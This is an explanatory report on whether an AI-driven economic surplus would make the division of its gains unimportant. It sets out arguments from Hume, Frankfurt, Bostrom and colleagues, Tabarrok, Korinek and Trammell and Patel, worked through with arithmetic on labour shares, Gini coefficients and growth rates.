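# Does extreme abundance make the distribution of AI gains less important?

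## What is being divided, and what counts as a share

The distribution of AI gains is how the extra income that artificial intelligence makes possible will be divided among people. Many economists who study advanced AI treat it as one of the main problems the technology would raise. Some writers think growth could largely remove the problem, because in a world a hundred times richer, a tiny fraction of the total would pay for an excellent life, and the size of each person's share would hardly matter. Their critics answer that shares will still determine who ranks above whom, who gets the things that stay scarce, who holds political power, and what humanity does with its resources.

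In this report, "surplus" means the output that AI adds to what the economy would have produced without it. A "share" is the fraction of income, wealth or control that a person, group or country holds, not the absolute amount.

A hypothetical country has one million households, each with an income of $50,000 a year. AI multiplies the country's output by 100, and one household, which owns the AI companies, takes 90% of the new total. Every other household's share falls from one millionth of the total to one ten-millionth, but its income rises to $500,000. A household's income is its share multiplied by the total, so when the total grows a hundredfold and the share falls to a tenth of what it was, income grows tenfold (100 × 1/10 = 10).

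### Four meanings of "distribution"

Whether the households have gained or lost depends on what "distribution" means. If it means the distribution of consumption (the goods and services they use), they have gained a great deal, at least for goods that have become plentiful.

Wealth is the assets a household owns, which the example doesn't specify. The $500,000 might be the return on shares the household owns or a yearly government payment to a household that owns nothing. Both pay for the same life this year, but the second household depends on the government. About a quarter of Americans already have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after AI can do all work.

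Rank is a household's place in the order from richest to poorest, and it can stay nearly the same while shares change a lot. The 999,999 ordinary households are still level with one another, and only one household has risen above them. But their distance from the top has grown, because the owner now has nine million times the income of anyone else.

Control over allocation is the power to decide what resources are used for, such as which factories to build, which research to fund, and whether to make more houses or more weapons. It can be unequal even when consumption is perfectly equal. Trammell and Patel consider an automated economy in which the state owns all the capital and pays out the proceeds equally. Everyone would consume the same amount, but the people who run the state would decide how all other resources were used. They think the main reason to keep private property in such a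 world would be to spread this power. They also note that two firms grow most of America's carrots and nobody worries, whereas equally concentrated ownership of capital in general would bring political and military power.

### Wages, ownership and the Gini coefficient

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. If a bakery adds $100 of value in an hour and pays its bakers $60, its labour share is 60 per cent. The other $40 goes to the owner. The capital share is the fraction of national income that owners receive. In the United States, the labour share of the nonfarm business sector was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

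Pay can rise even as labour's share falls. Suppose the bakery buys an oven that doubles the value added to $200 and raises the wage bill to $90. Labour's share drops to 45 per cent, but the bakers earn 50 per cent more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) makes the same point about the American economy, where it estimates that the labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. In its model, which assumes competitive markets, further automation would lower labour's share again and raise the average wage, though some sectors would lose and inequality would grow. But pay is not guaranteed to rise when labour's share falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent over the year to mid-2026, while hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation.

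The labour share matters for inequality because people own labour much more evenly than they own capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone "has exactly one brain". Skills differ only within limits, but there is no such limit on how much capital a person can own, and families pass capital on. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

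Economists measure such differences with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is the average gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. If half a town earns $1 an hour and the other half $3, the average gap is $1, the average wage is $2 and the Gini is 0.25. If every wage is multiplied by a hundred, the Gini is still 0.25. It is designed this way, so it does not show whether the poorest are hungry or comfortable. In the imagined country, the Gini jumps from 0 to about 0.9 as every household becomes at least ten times richer.

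For the United States, Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those stocks, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If nearly all income came from ownership instead of work, the income Gini would rise towards the wealth Gini, even if everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

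The dispute also depends on diminishing returns. Each further unit of wealth adds less value to its holder than the one before. A family gains far more from its first heated room in winter than from its tenth. Economists already use the idea to argue for caution about AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Jones that, on standard assumptions about diminishing returns, even explosive growth would not compensate for a small risk of catastrophe to humanity. But extra wealth can still have some value when returns diminish, so how much its distribution matters depends heavily on how quickly that value falls.

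### Machines that help and machines that replace

For two centuries, machines have mostly made workers more valuable. A hammer is useless without a hand, and a third hammer adds little for a person with two hands. So as capital accumulated, its owners competed for workers and wages rose. Trammell and Patel compare capital in this period to wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if all the owners dig until water is plentiful, its price collapses, their combined income falls, and everyone who drinks benefits.

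A machine that can do the whole job breaks this mechanism. Korinek (2024) shows the change with two formulas in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour, the input nobody can manufacture. Once machines match people at every task, output becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M). The machines, M, add to the workforce, and factories can make more of them without limit. Labour is then no longer scarce, and wages eventually fall.

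Growiec and colleagues use a more flexible formula, which allows for the cases in between. They combine human cognitive work, H, with the work of AI into a total cognitive input, S:

S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The number β sets the weight of human work, and ω sets how well AI can stand in for people. With β = ½, one unit of human work and one unit of AI produce a total of 1. Raising AI to a thousand units increases the total to just under 2 if ω = −1, where human work and AI depend on each other, and to about 500 if ω = 1, where AI is a full replacement. If pay follows contribution, the formula also gives people's share of what the economy pays for cognitive work. With a thousand units of AI, that share is 99.9 per cent when AI is a tool (ω = −1) and 0.1 per cent when it is a replacement (ω = 1).

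Growiec and colleagues add a middle stage, in which AI can do some essential tasks alone but others still need a person. In the final stage, full automation, machines can do all work at least as well and as cheaply as people. The researchers expect income at that stage to go mainly to the owners of computing hardware and robots, because software is easy to copy and hardware is the slowest part of the system to expand. Hardware's share of income would rise towards 100%.

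### How large a surplus

People who say that AI will make the world rich mean very different amounts. The smallest is growth of a few per cent a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with a typical 2.0 per cent in other medium-run forecasts. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts raised their forecast only to about 4 per cent.

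*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' own figure for that rapid case as 3.5 per cent. That would produce an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, a quarter larger. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last reached in 1939.

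Explosive growth means that output multiplies tenfold or more within a few decades. In one of Korinek's scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years and growth settles at 18 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Because growth compounds, the differences in output between these forecasts become much larger than the differences in their annual growth rates.

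| Growth a year | Origin of the figure | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Korinek, business as usual | 116 | 233 |
| 2.5% | Karger and colleagues, expected case | 93 | 186 |
| 4% | Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | 59 | 117 |
| 18% | Korinek, full automation | 14 | 28 |

Sources disagree about why the forecasts differ so much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap largely to AI researchers expecting machines with general human-level ability while most economists do not. The survey found instead that its experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI would become. Part of the reason may be that an AI that surpasses people at most, but not all, tasks leaves some that only people can do, and those can hold back everything else.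 *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies checking the machines' work as the last such bottleneck, and argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of a job, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight would prevent runaway growth.

The largest surplus lies beyond Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources in space among the hard-to-reverse decisions that fast progress would force on the world. In a note introducing *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Patel imagines the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". *How to Make the Future Better* discusses limits on claiming such resources that might take effect once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. No household could consume resources on this scale, so a share of them would consist almost entirely of control over them.

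The case for ignoring shares therefore depends on how much larger the economy becomes. If it is a quarter larger, any household whose share falls by more than a fifth ends up poorer, and one that loses nine tenths of its share has an eighth of the income it could otherwise have expected. If it is a hundred times larger, a household could lose 98 per cent of its share and still double its income.

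### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument that shares will stop mattering runs as follows.

1. The surplus will be huge.
2. Everyone will receive some of it.
3. Beyond plenty, extra wealth is worth little to the person who holds it.
4. Therefore it matters little how large anyone's share is.

Economists who expect growth of a few per cent a year reject premise 1. People who fear that companies and states will fight harder over a larger surplus also reject it, because a war or a reckless race could destroy the surplus before anyone divided it. Others expect that rivals with so much to gain will find it easier to settle.

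The word "some" in premise 2 could mean a comfortable income or a few dollars. To support the conclusion, it has to mean a high floor, a guaranteed minimum standard of living for everyone. Such a floor would be cheap. Korinek observes that a "small sliver" of the rising output could compensate every worker whose labour had lost its value, though he adds that the politics might be hard. Somebody has to decide to hand the sliver over, and the dispute about bargaining power is about why they would do so once they no longer need anyone's work. The problem is sharper between countries. Poor countries have caught up by putting under-used labour to work with imported machinery, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working under full automation. The history of oil and mineral booms gives some evidence on whether sudden wealth reaches people who don't own its source. The Windfall Clause, a promise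 by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, is an attempt to make premise 2 true in advance.

Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. Growth ordinarily reaches people who own little through wages, which rise as long as labour is a bottleneck, but growth is fastest when labour stops being one. In Korinek's scenario with 18 per cent growth, wages climb for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages could follow other paths, including an early collapse and later recovery, and Trammell and Patel allow that pay could be very high in absolute terms even under full automation. Still, the larger the surplus someone predicts, the less they can rely on the labour market to spread it.

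Research on income and well-being bears directly on premise 3, as do two objections. The first is that some goods stay fixed in supply however rich the world becomes, and people with small shares may be outbid for them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) constructs a model economy in which high consumption for everyone coexists with very unequal access to such goods, though the paper discloses that its proofs had not yet had a final manual check. The second objection is that some people have aims that can never be fully satisfied. Someone who wants to relieve as much suffering as possible, or to spread a religion, can always use twice the resources.

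The conclusion can be challenged even if all three premises are true, because the premises concern what people consume, while the conclusion covers shares of every kind, including rank and control over allocation. Control also matters for premise 2, because a floor lasts only as long as the people able to remove it choose to keep it. If the 999,999 households in the imagined country each receive their $500,000 a year as a government payment, next year's payment depends on whether the state can still tax the household that has the rest.

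## The case that a large enough surplus makes shares unimportant

People who think shares will stop mattering usually accept that they matter today. They think shares matter because there isn't enough for everyone, so the reason to care about them would fade once everyone had plenty. Philosophers made this argument long before anyone connected it with AI, and people still disagree about the conditions those philosophers attached to it.

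### Hume, Marx and Frankfurt

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a world in which nature gave everyone everything they could want, without work or risk of shortage. He argued that nobody there would have thought of justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property. Those rules exist because what one person takes, another loses. If a thief picks an apple and the tree's owner can reach up for another just as good, the owner has lost nothing, and a rule about whose apple it was would serve no purpose. Hume had already written in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage that *Justice and Property* reprints, that "perfect abundance of every thing" would make justice useless.

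Hume's evidence came from goods that were already plentiful. Nobody owned the air, and in fertile countries with few inhabitants nobody bothered to own land. Where water was scarcer than land, people might own the water and leave the land open to all. On this account, abundance removes the need for property one good at a time, and people still divide up whatever stays scarce. Hume also imagined a very high level of abundance, in which everyone has all that their "most voracious appetites can want". An economy a hundred times larger than today's could still fall short of that.

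Hume thought that, in the world as it is, inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. He still opposed enforced equality because he expected it to discourage work and require a tyranny to police it.

Karl Marx, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), expected a communist society to pass through two stages. In the first, workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and exchange them for goods that took as many hours to make. Marx saw that this would leave some people worse off than others, because some workers are stronger and some have more children to support, but he thought such defects were inevitable at that stage. Society could stop measuring contributions and give to each according to their needs only once "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly."

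Besides abundance, Marx required that workers already own the land and machines in common. He thought it a mistake to put the main stress on how society divides consumer goods, because that division follows from who owns the means of producing them. In the imagined country where one household owns the AI companies, the common ownership condition is not met, no matter how much the economy produces.

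The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1987 essay, "Equality as a Moral Ideal", that morality requires each person to have enough, not that everyone have the same amount. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight. Frankfurt thought that poverty troubles people because the poor have too little, and that they mistake this for an objection to others having more. If he is right, a surplus that gives everyone enough removes the moral problem, however much the richest household takes.

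The case for ignoring shares depends on Frankfurt's claim that inequality among people who all have enough has no moral importance in itself. This is more disputed than the claim that everyone should have enough, which few people deny. Egalitarians can accept that everyone should have enough and still object to inequality above that level, for instance because it lets some people dominate the rest.

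### Forty thousand dollars for everyone

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass people in general intelligence. It describes a possible economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would be enough to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and also provide excellent healthcare and entertainment.

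Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people then alive would cost $304 trillion a year. If that is 5 per cent of world output, total output must be about $6,000 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries than in rich ones. The economy would therefore have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings.

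The required increase in output has since fallen. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates, and the IMF (2025) projected $209 trillion at purchasing power parity. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025) gives the per-person figures as $14,554 and $25,955 respectively. For 5 per cent of output to equal $40,000 per person, output per person would have to reach $800,000, a rise of about 55-fold at market exchange rates or 31-fold at purchasing power parity.

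| Measure | World output, 2017 | Growth needed from 2017 | World output, 2025 | Growth needed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $81 trillion | 75-fold | $118 trillion | 55-fold |
| Purchasing power parity | $128 trillion | 48-fold | $209 trillion | 31-fold |

Some of this apparent progress is inflation, because $40,000 buys less than it did in 2017. If prices have risen by a quarter, a floor with the same buying power would be $50,000, and the multiples would rise back to 69 and 39.

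If the population stayed constant and the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would reach the 31-fold mark in about 173 years and the 55-fold mark in about 202. At 18 per cent a year, the rate in Korinek's full-automation scenario, it would reach them in about 21 and 24 years. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

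They argue that such a floor would be easier to defend than a basic income is today, because it would buy each person far more and take a smaller fraction of output. It would also avoid the usual worry that people with a guaranteed income will work less, since the economy would no longer need their work.

An affordable floor still needs someone willing to pay for it. The same 5 per cent of world output would already give every person about $730 a year at market exchange rates, a large sum in the poorest countries, yet no such payment exists. Supporters of the abundance argument can reply that 5 per cent is a heavier burden in a poor world than in a rich one. That is plausible, but it depends on how generous or constrained the payers will be, which can't be determined from output figures.

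The result also depends on what counts as enough. A payment of $40,000 is nearly three times today's average output per person at market exchange rates, but less than many workers in rich countries earn. An engineer who lost a $100,000 salary and received the payment instead would be much poorer despite the abundance. The world economy would have to be 77 to 137 times its present size to pay everyone $100,000 from 5 per cent of output.

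### A little instead of nothing

Bostrom and colleagues go further and argue that a state's wealth changes how much its generosity matters. If a poor state gives 0.1 per cent of its output to foreigners, the sum is too small to change much. An extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same 0.1 per cent, so it is crucial that it gives that much rather than nothing. In a really extreme case, they write, it might not matter so much whether the state gives 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent.

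Suppose 0.1 per cent of the rich state's output would give each person abroad $100,000 a year. Sharing that much would lift a destitute family out of poverty for good. Sharing 1 per cent would raise each person's income to $1 million, and sharing 10 per cent would raise it to $10 million. But if extra income matters much less as people get richer, most of the benefit comes from the first $100,000.

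The same reasoning applies to other aims that a limited amount of money can satisfy. In another of their examples, a planner cares mostly about citizens who want cheap meat and a little about the welfare of farm animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming. As the country grows richer, more expensive meat becomes a smaller sacrifice, and she eventually acts to discourage factory farming. A planner who cares more about animals acts sooner, and one who doesn't care about them at all never acts, however rich the country becomes.

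Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when resources are extremely abundant, the most important thing is to make it unlikely that altruism is zero, and raising its average level matters less. They call this goal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. Suppose one policy gives a super-rich state an even chance of donating 10 per cent of its output or nothing, while another guarantees a donation of 0.1 per cent. The first policy's average donation is 5 per cent, fifty times the guaranteed amount, but by their reasoning the second is better.

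They also appeal to moral uncertainty. Under extreme abundance, a ruler who thinks a moral claim is probably mistaken, but isn't sure, might as well satisfy it, because doing so would take a tiny fraction of the available resources.

The argument works only for aims that conflict because resources are limited. If a majority objects to a minority's way of life, extra wealth doesn't remove the objection. The argument also doesn't apply to people with linear values, who always value 10 per cent of the total a hundred times as much as 0.1 per cent.

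The argument also leaves the problem of keeping altruism above zero. Bostrom and colleagues name two ways to do it. Many people with different values could each keep some influence over the future, which requires a wide distribution of power. Or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be slightly generous, in which case altruism depends on that actor's character.

They don't conclude that shares in general are unimportant. In the same paper, they warn that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support and take more of the national output, and they recommend spreading power widely enough for people to control their own lives. They also argue that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of building superintelligence, so fairness entitles her to a commensurate part of the benefit. If the risk were large, a bare minimum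 might not be enough to meet that standard.

### How far labour's share can fall

People without capital can gain from growth through wages as well as through a floor. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) calculated how far labour's share could fall before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI.

He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and workers would receive 60 per cent of it. Starting from an economy of $100, output after ten years would be $121.90, and workers would receive $73.14. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, output after ten years is $259.37 instead. Workers still earn $73.14 if their share is 73.14 divided by 259.37, or 28 per cent. In symbols, the break-even share is

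60% × (1.02 / 1.10)^10 ≈ 28%.

At 5 per cent growth, the economy ends up about 34 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, and the break-even share is about 45 per cent.

Tabarrok then compares three views of the future. In the econ-pessimist view, which follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI is not productive enough to replace much labour profitably. In the econ-optimist view, which is close to Tabarrok's own, automation also creates new tasks for people. The techno-optimist view, which follows Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI displaces three quarters of labour income while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. Tabarrok calculates the transfer needed to raise total labour income to the path it would have followed without AI. The columns on labour income and the surplus follow from his figures by the same arithmetic.

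| View | Growth a year | Labour's share after ten years | Labour income before any transfer, compared with no AI | Surplus as a percentage of GDP | Transfer needed as a percentage of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 5% lower | 1% | 2.7% |
| Econ-optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | 5% higher | 18% | none |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 19% lower | 53% | 5.3% |

The techno-optimist case surprised Tabarrok most. Workers receive less than a quarter of output, yet a transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP, a tenth of the surplus, would fully compensate them. In the econ-pessimist case the transfer is smaller but is nearly three times the surplus, because owners would have to return income that AI had moved to them from workers and also share a very small gain. Tabarrok says that redistribution becomes very difficult if labour's share collapses while growth stays ordinary.

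He adds that the government could deliver much of the compensation by changing what it taxes. US federal payroll taxes, which fall on wages, raise about 6 per cent of GDP. If a broad tax on consumption replaced them, people who live off capital would contribute part of that revenue.

However, workers can be made whole without receiving any of the gain. At the break-even share of 28 per cent, workers receive $73.14, the same as they would without AI. The owners of capital receive the entire surplus, which raises their income from $48.76 to $186.23, almost four times as much. Someone who shares Frankfurt's view may not mind, provided that $73.14 is enough, but the result gives no reason to think that workers would be living in abundance.

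The ten-year horizon also matters, because growth takes time to compound while employers can replace workers quickly. If labour's share fell to 22.9 per cent after five years instead of ten, the transfer needed then would be 18 per cent of GDP. The transfer shrinks as a share of GDP if fast growth continues. Even if labour's share fell to zero, the transfer would be 28 per cent of GDP after ten years of 10 per cent growth, 13 per cent after twenty and 6 per cent after thirty. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who can wait than for those who lose their jobs at the start.

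### Gains and losses within the workforce

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, divides workers into two groups. People in cognitive occupations, such as managers and office staff, face direct competition from AI, while everyone else, including electricians and builders, does not. The paper follows both groups to 2030 in three scenarios, which illustrate what different assumptions imply and have no probabilities attached.

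In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does 90 per cent of that work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
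| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, because labour's share falls by a quarter while the economy grows by a third. Tabarrok's method would therefore require no transfer. But on these figures, workers' share of the surplus shrinks as the surplus grows, from roughly a fifth in the modest scenario to a tenth in the substantial one and about 1 per cent in the extreme one, where almost all of it goes to capital.

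The steady total also combines a large loss for cognitive workers with a large gain for other workers. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI and hold about a fifth fewer jobs, so their total pay falls by 31 per cent. Wages in other occupations rise by 33.6 per cent, because a larger economy needs more of the work that AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent ahead. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and they say there is no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

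Electricians and builders do well in the model partly because it leaves out rapid progress in robots. Under full automation, machines would compete for their work too, so their gains could no longer offset office workers' losses.

The outcome also depends on how quickly the economy can add machines and other capital. If capital grows slowly, the people who already own it collect more of the gain. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with slow capital growth, the average wage fell 9.2 per cent below its path without AI, compared with a rise of 30.1 per cent above that path when capital could expand without limit at an unchanged return. In another of their cases, AI replaces many workers without being much better than they were, and GDP rises by only 7.2 per cent. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84 per cent of the gain, which is still possible but leaves little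 over.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks the 9 per cent figure makes the problem look worse than it is. When he ran the same model for ten years, only the modest scenario required a net transfer to labour as a whole. He also expects much of the adjustment to happen without retraining, as older workers retire and young people choose different jobs, such as nursing instead of accounting. He grants that this turnover would do little by 2030.

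Tabarrok also calculates that moving a dollar of tax from wages to consumption would save workers 55 cents, if labour receives 45 per cent of income and, in the long run, accounts for about 45 per cent of consumption. Moving taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would then save them 2.75 per cent of GDP without raising total revenue. The unemployed, who pay no tax on wages, would still need direct payments.

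As precedents, he cites American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payment of roughly 5 per cent of GDP to slave owners when it abolished slavery. Both show that a government can find large sums quickly. But the American payments were an emergency measure and the British one was a single settlement, whereas cognitive workers would need 9 per cent every year for as long as their losses lasted. The British case is also poor evidence that compensation reaches people who lack power, because the money went to property owners with influence in Parliament and the people they had enslaved received none of it.

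### Other people's galaxies

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the view that inequality is bad in itself. He was replying to Trammell and Patel's prediction that the heirs of today's investors could end up owning galaxies. If he had a thousand times what he has now, and neither he nor the people he loves aged or died, he would accept others owning galaxies: "Sign me the hell up." He asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy, and says a person's absolute level of consumption matters most. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even if ordinary people have $10 million a year, but Mowshowitz thinks it is perfectly fine.

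His offer is far more generous than the floor in the cornucopia. A person on $40,000 a year would receive $40 million and would also escape ageing and death. That person would find it easier to be indifferent to other people's wealth than someone whose payment only replaced a lost salary.

Mowshowitz also attaches two conditions. People must have a "stable political economy" in which they can enjoy their money in peace, and they must already have solved the other problems that advanced AI would bring. He accepts only for the sake of argument that people would still control the AI systems and own most of the capital, and that governments would respect property and still be able to collect taxes. He thinks a world with all these features makes little sense, and he considers whether humans stay in control a more urgent question than which humans own what.

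Even if the conditions hold, he doesn't expect markets to provide for everyone. Prices would fall and quality would rise, but a person with no capital and no wage would still starve. Someone would have to redistribute, and he thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone alive and give them great material wealth. He calls such support charity once the recipients have no leverage, whether it comes from a government or private donors.

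He concedes that his opponents have one good argument, which is that enough wealth soon becomes power. The owners of galaxies could then undo the stable politics that he and everyone else would depend on.

Hume imagined a similar relationship, in which rational creatures lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or even to make their anger felt. He thought common humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could own nothing securely. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. In his account, the rules of property are useless under both extreme abundance and extreme weakness. People living on a small share of a vast surplus might experience both at once.

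## The case that shares go on mattering

Someone who enters an age of abundance with a small share might hope to earn a larger one later, as many people born poor have done. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove most of the ways to do this, and that the gap between the largest fortunes and all others would then keep widening. Some philosophers think such a gap would be wrong even if nobody were poor.

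### How accumulation used to correct itself

The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better managers. Among America's largest university endowments, for example, the bigger funds earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010.

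Trammell and Patel accept both facts but think Piketty was wrong about the past, because he assumed that machines could easily take the place of workers. Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution. In an example from the economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms use 20 per cent more equipment per worker in response, the elasticity is about 2.

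Suppose owners receive 40 per cent of national income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on each machine falls to a quarter of its old level relative to wages. Owners have twice as many machines earning a quarter as much, so their share of income drops to 25 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the relative return falls by only 29 per cent, and the owners' share rises to about 49 per cent. In general, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes in proportion to

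(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, accumulation by the rich shifts income towards workers. When it is above 1, accumulation shifts income towards owners.

The evidence indicates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has historically been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, as one would expect if labour were the scarce input.

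Robots and AI that could do any job would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well above 1. Even with an elasticity of 2, ten doublings of capital per worker would raise capital owners' share of income from 40 to about 96 per cent, although wages would still be rising.

### Two fortunes over a century

If nearly all income came from capital, the American income Gini would rise from 0.42 towards 0.75, the Gini for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher still, because poorer people own assets that would gain less. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and houses don't help build or run machines. Robot factories might one day need land, but raw land makes up little of a house's value, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares would gain most, especially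 those in young private companies, and the Gini for company shares is already above 0.9.

Trammell and Patel think the income Gini would settle at some high level, such as 0.95, if everyone then paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, and had the same saving rate and return. The highest national Gini on record is 0.63. They expect the gap to keep growing after that, because saving rates and returns will differ between people.

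A fortune's growth rate is its return multiplied by the fraction of that return its owner reinvests. If a family earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it, its fortune grows at 10 per cent a year. If it reinvests only four fifths, its fortune grows at 8 per cent, the same rate as if it had earned 8 per cent and reinvested everything. Two fortunes that start at $1 million and grow at 10 and 8 per cent develop as follows.

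| Years | Fortune growing at 8% | Fortune growing at 10% | Slower family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 50 | $47 million | $117 million | 29% |
| 100 | $2.2 billion | $13.8 billion | 14% |
| 200 | $4.8 trillion | $190 trillion | 2.5% |

After a century, the family that reinvests less is 2,200 times richer than when it started, and the family that reinvests more is six times as rich as that. The ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 38 years without limit, although the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1. If full automation raised returns to 100 per cent a year, the same difference in reinvestment would double the ratio in under seven years.

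The gap in saving will persist as long as some people save more than others, for whatever reason. The gap in returns is less certain, because it depends on who can buy which investments. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Much of their value lies in secret technology, so outsiders struggle to value them, and only large investors can afford to investigate. AI might make such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

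### Why ranks would stop changing

A person with no capital can overtake a rich one today by founding a company. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine attributes this to the difficulty of buying talent. The Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with the earnings of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project. Investors often can't tell who is talented, and the most talented people may refuse to be hired because they have a mission of their own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best AI worker. A venture fund could start hundreds of companies without looking for founders. Laine concludes that people who hold significant capital when AI replaces labour would have a permanent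 advantage.

Inheritance would also change. Today young people save from their wages, and when they are old their capital equips the next generation of workers and raises its pay. Without wages, children would have only what their parents gave them. An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally makes them spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if those assets earned several times as much.

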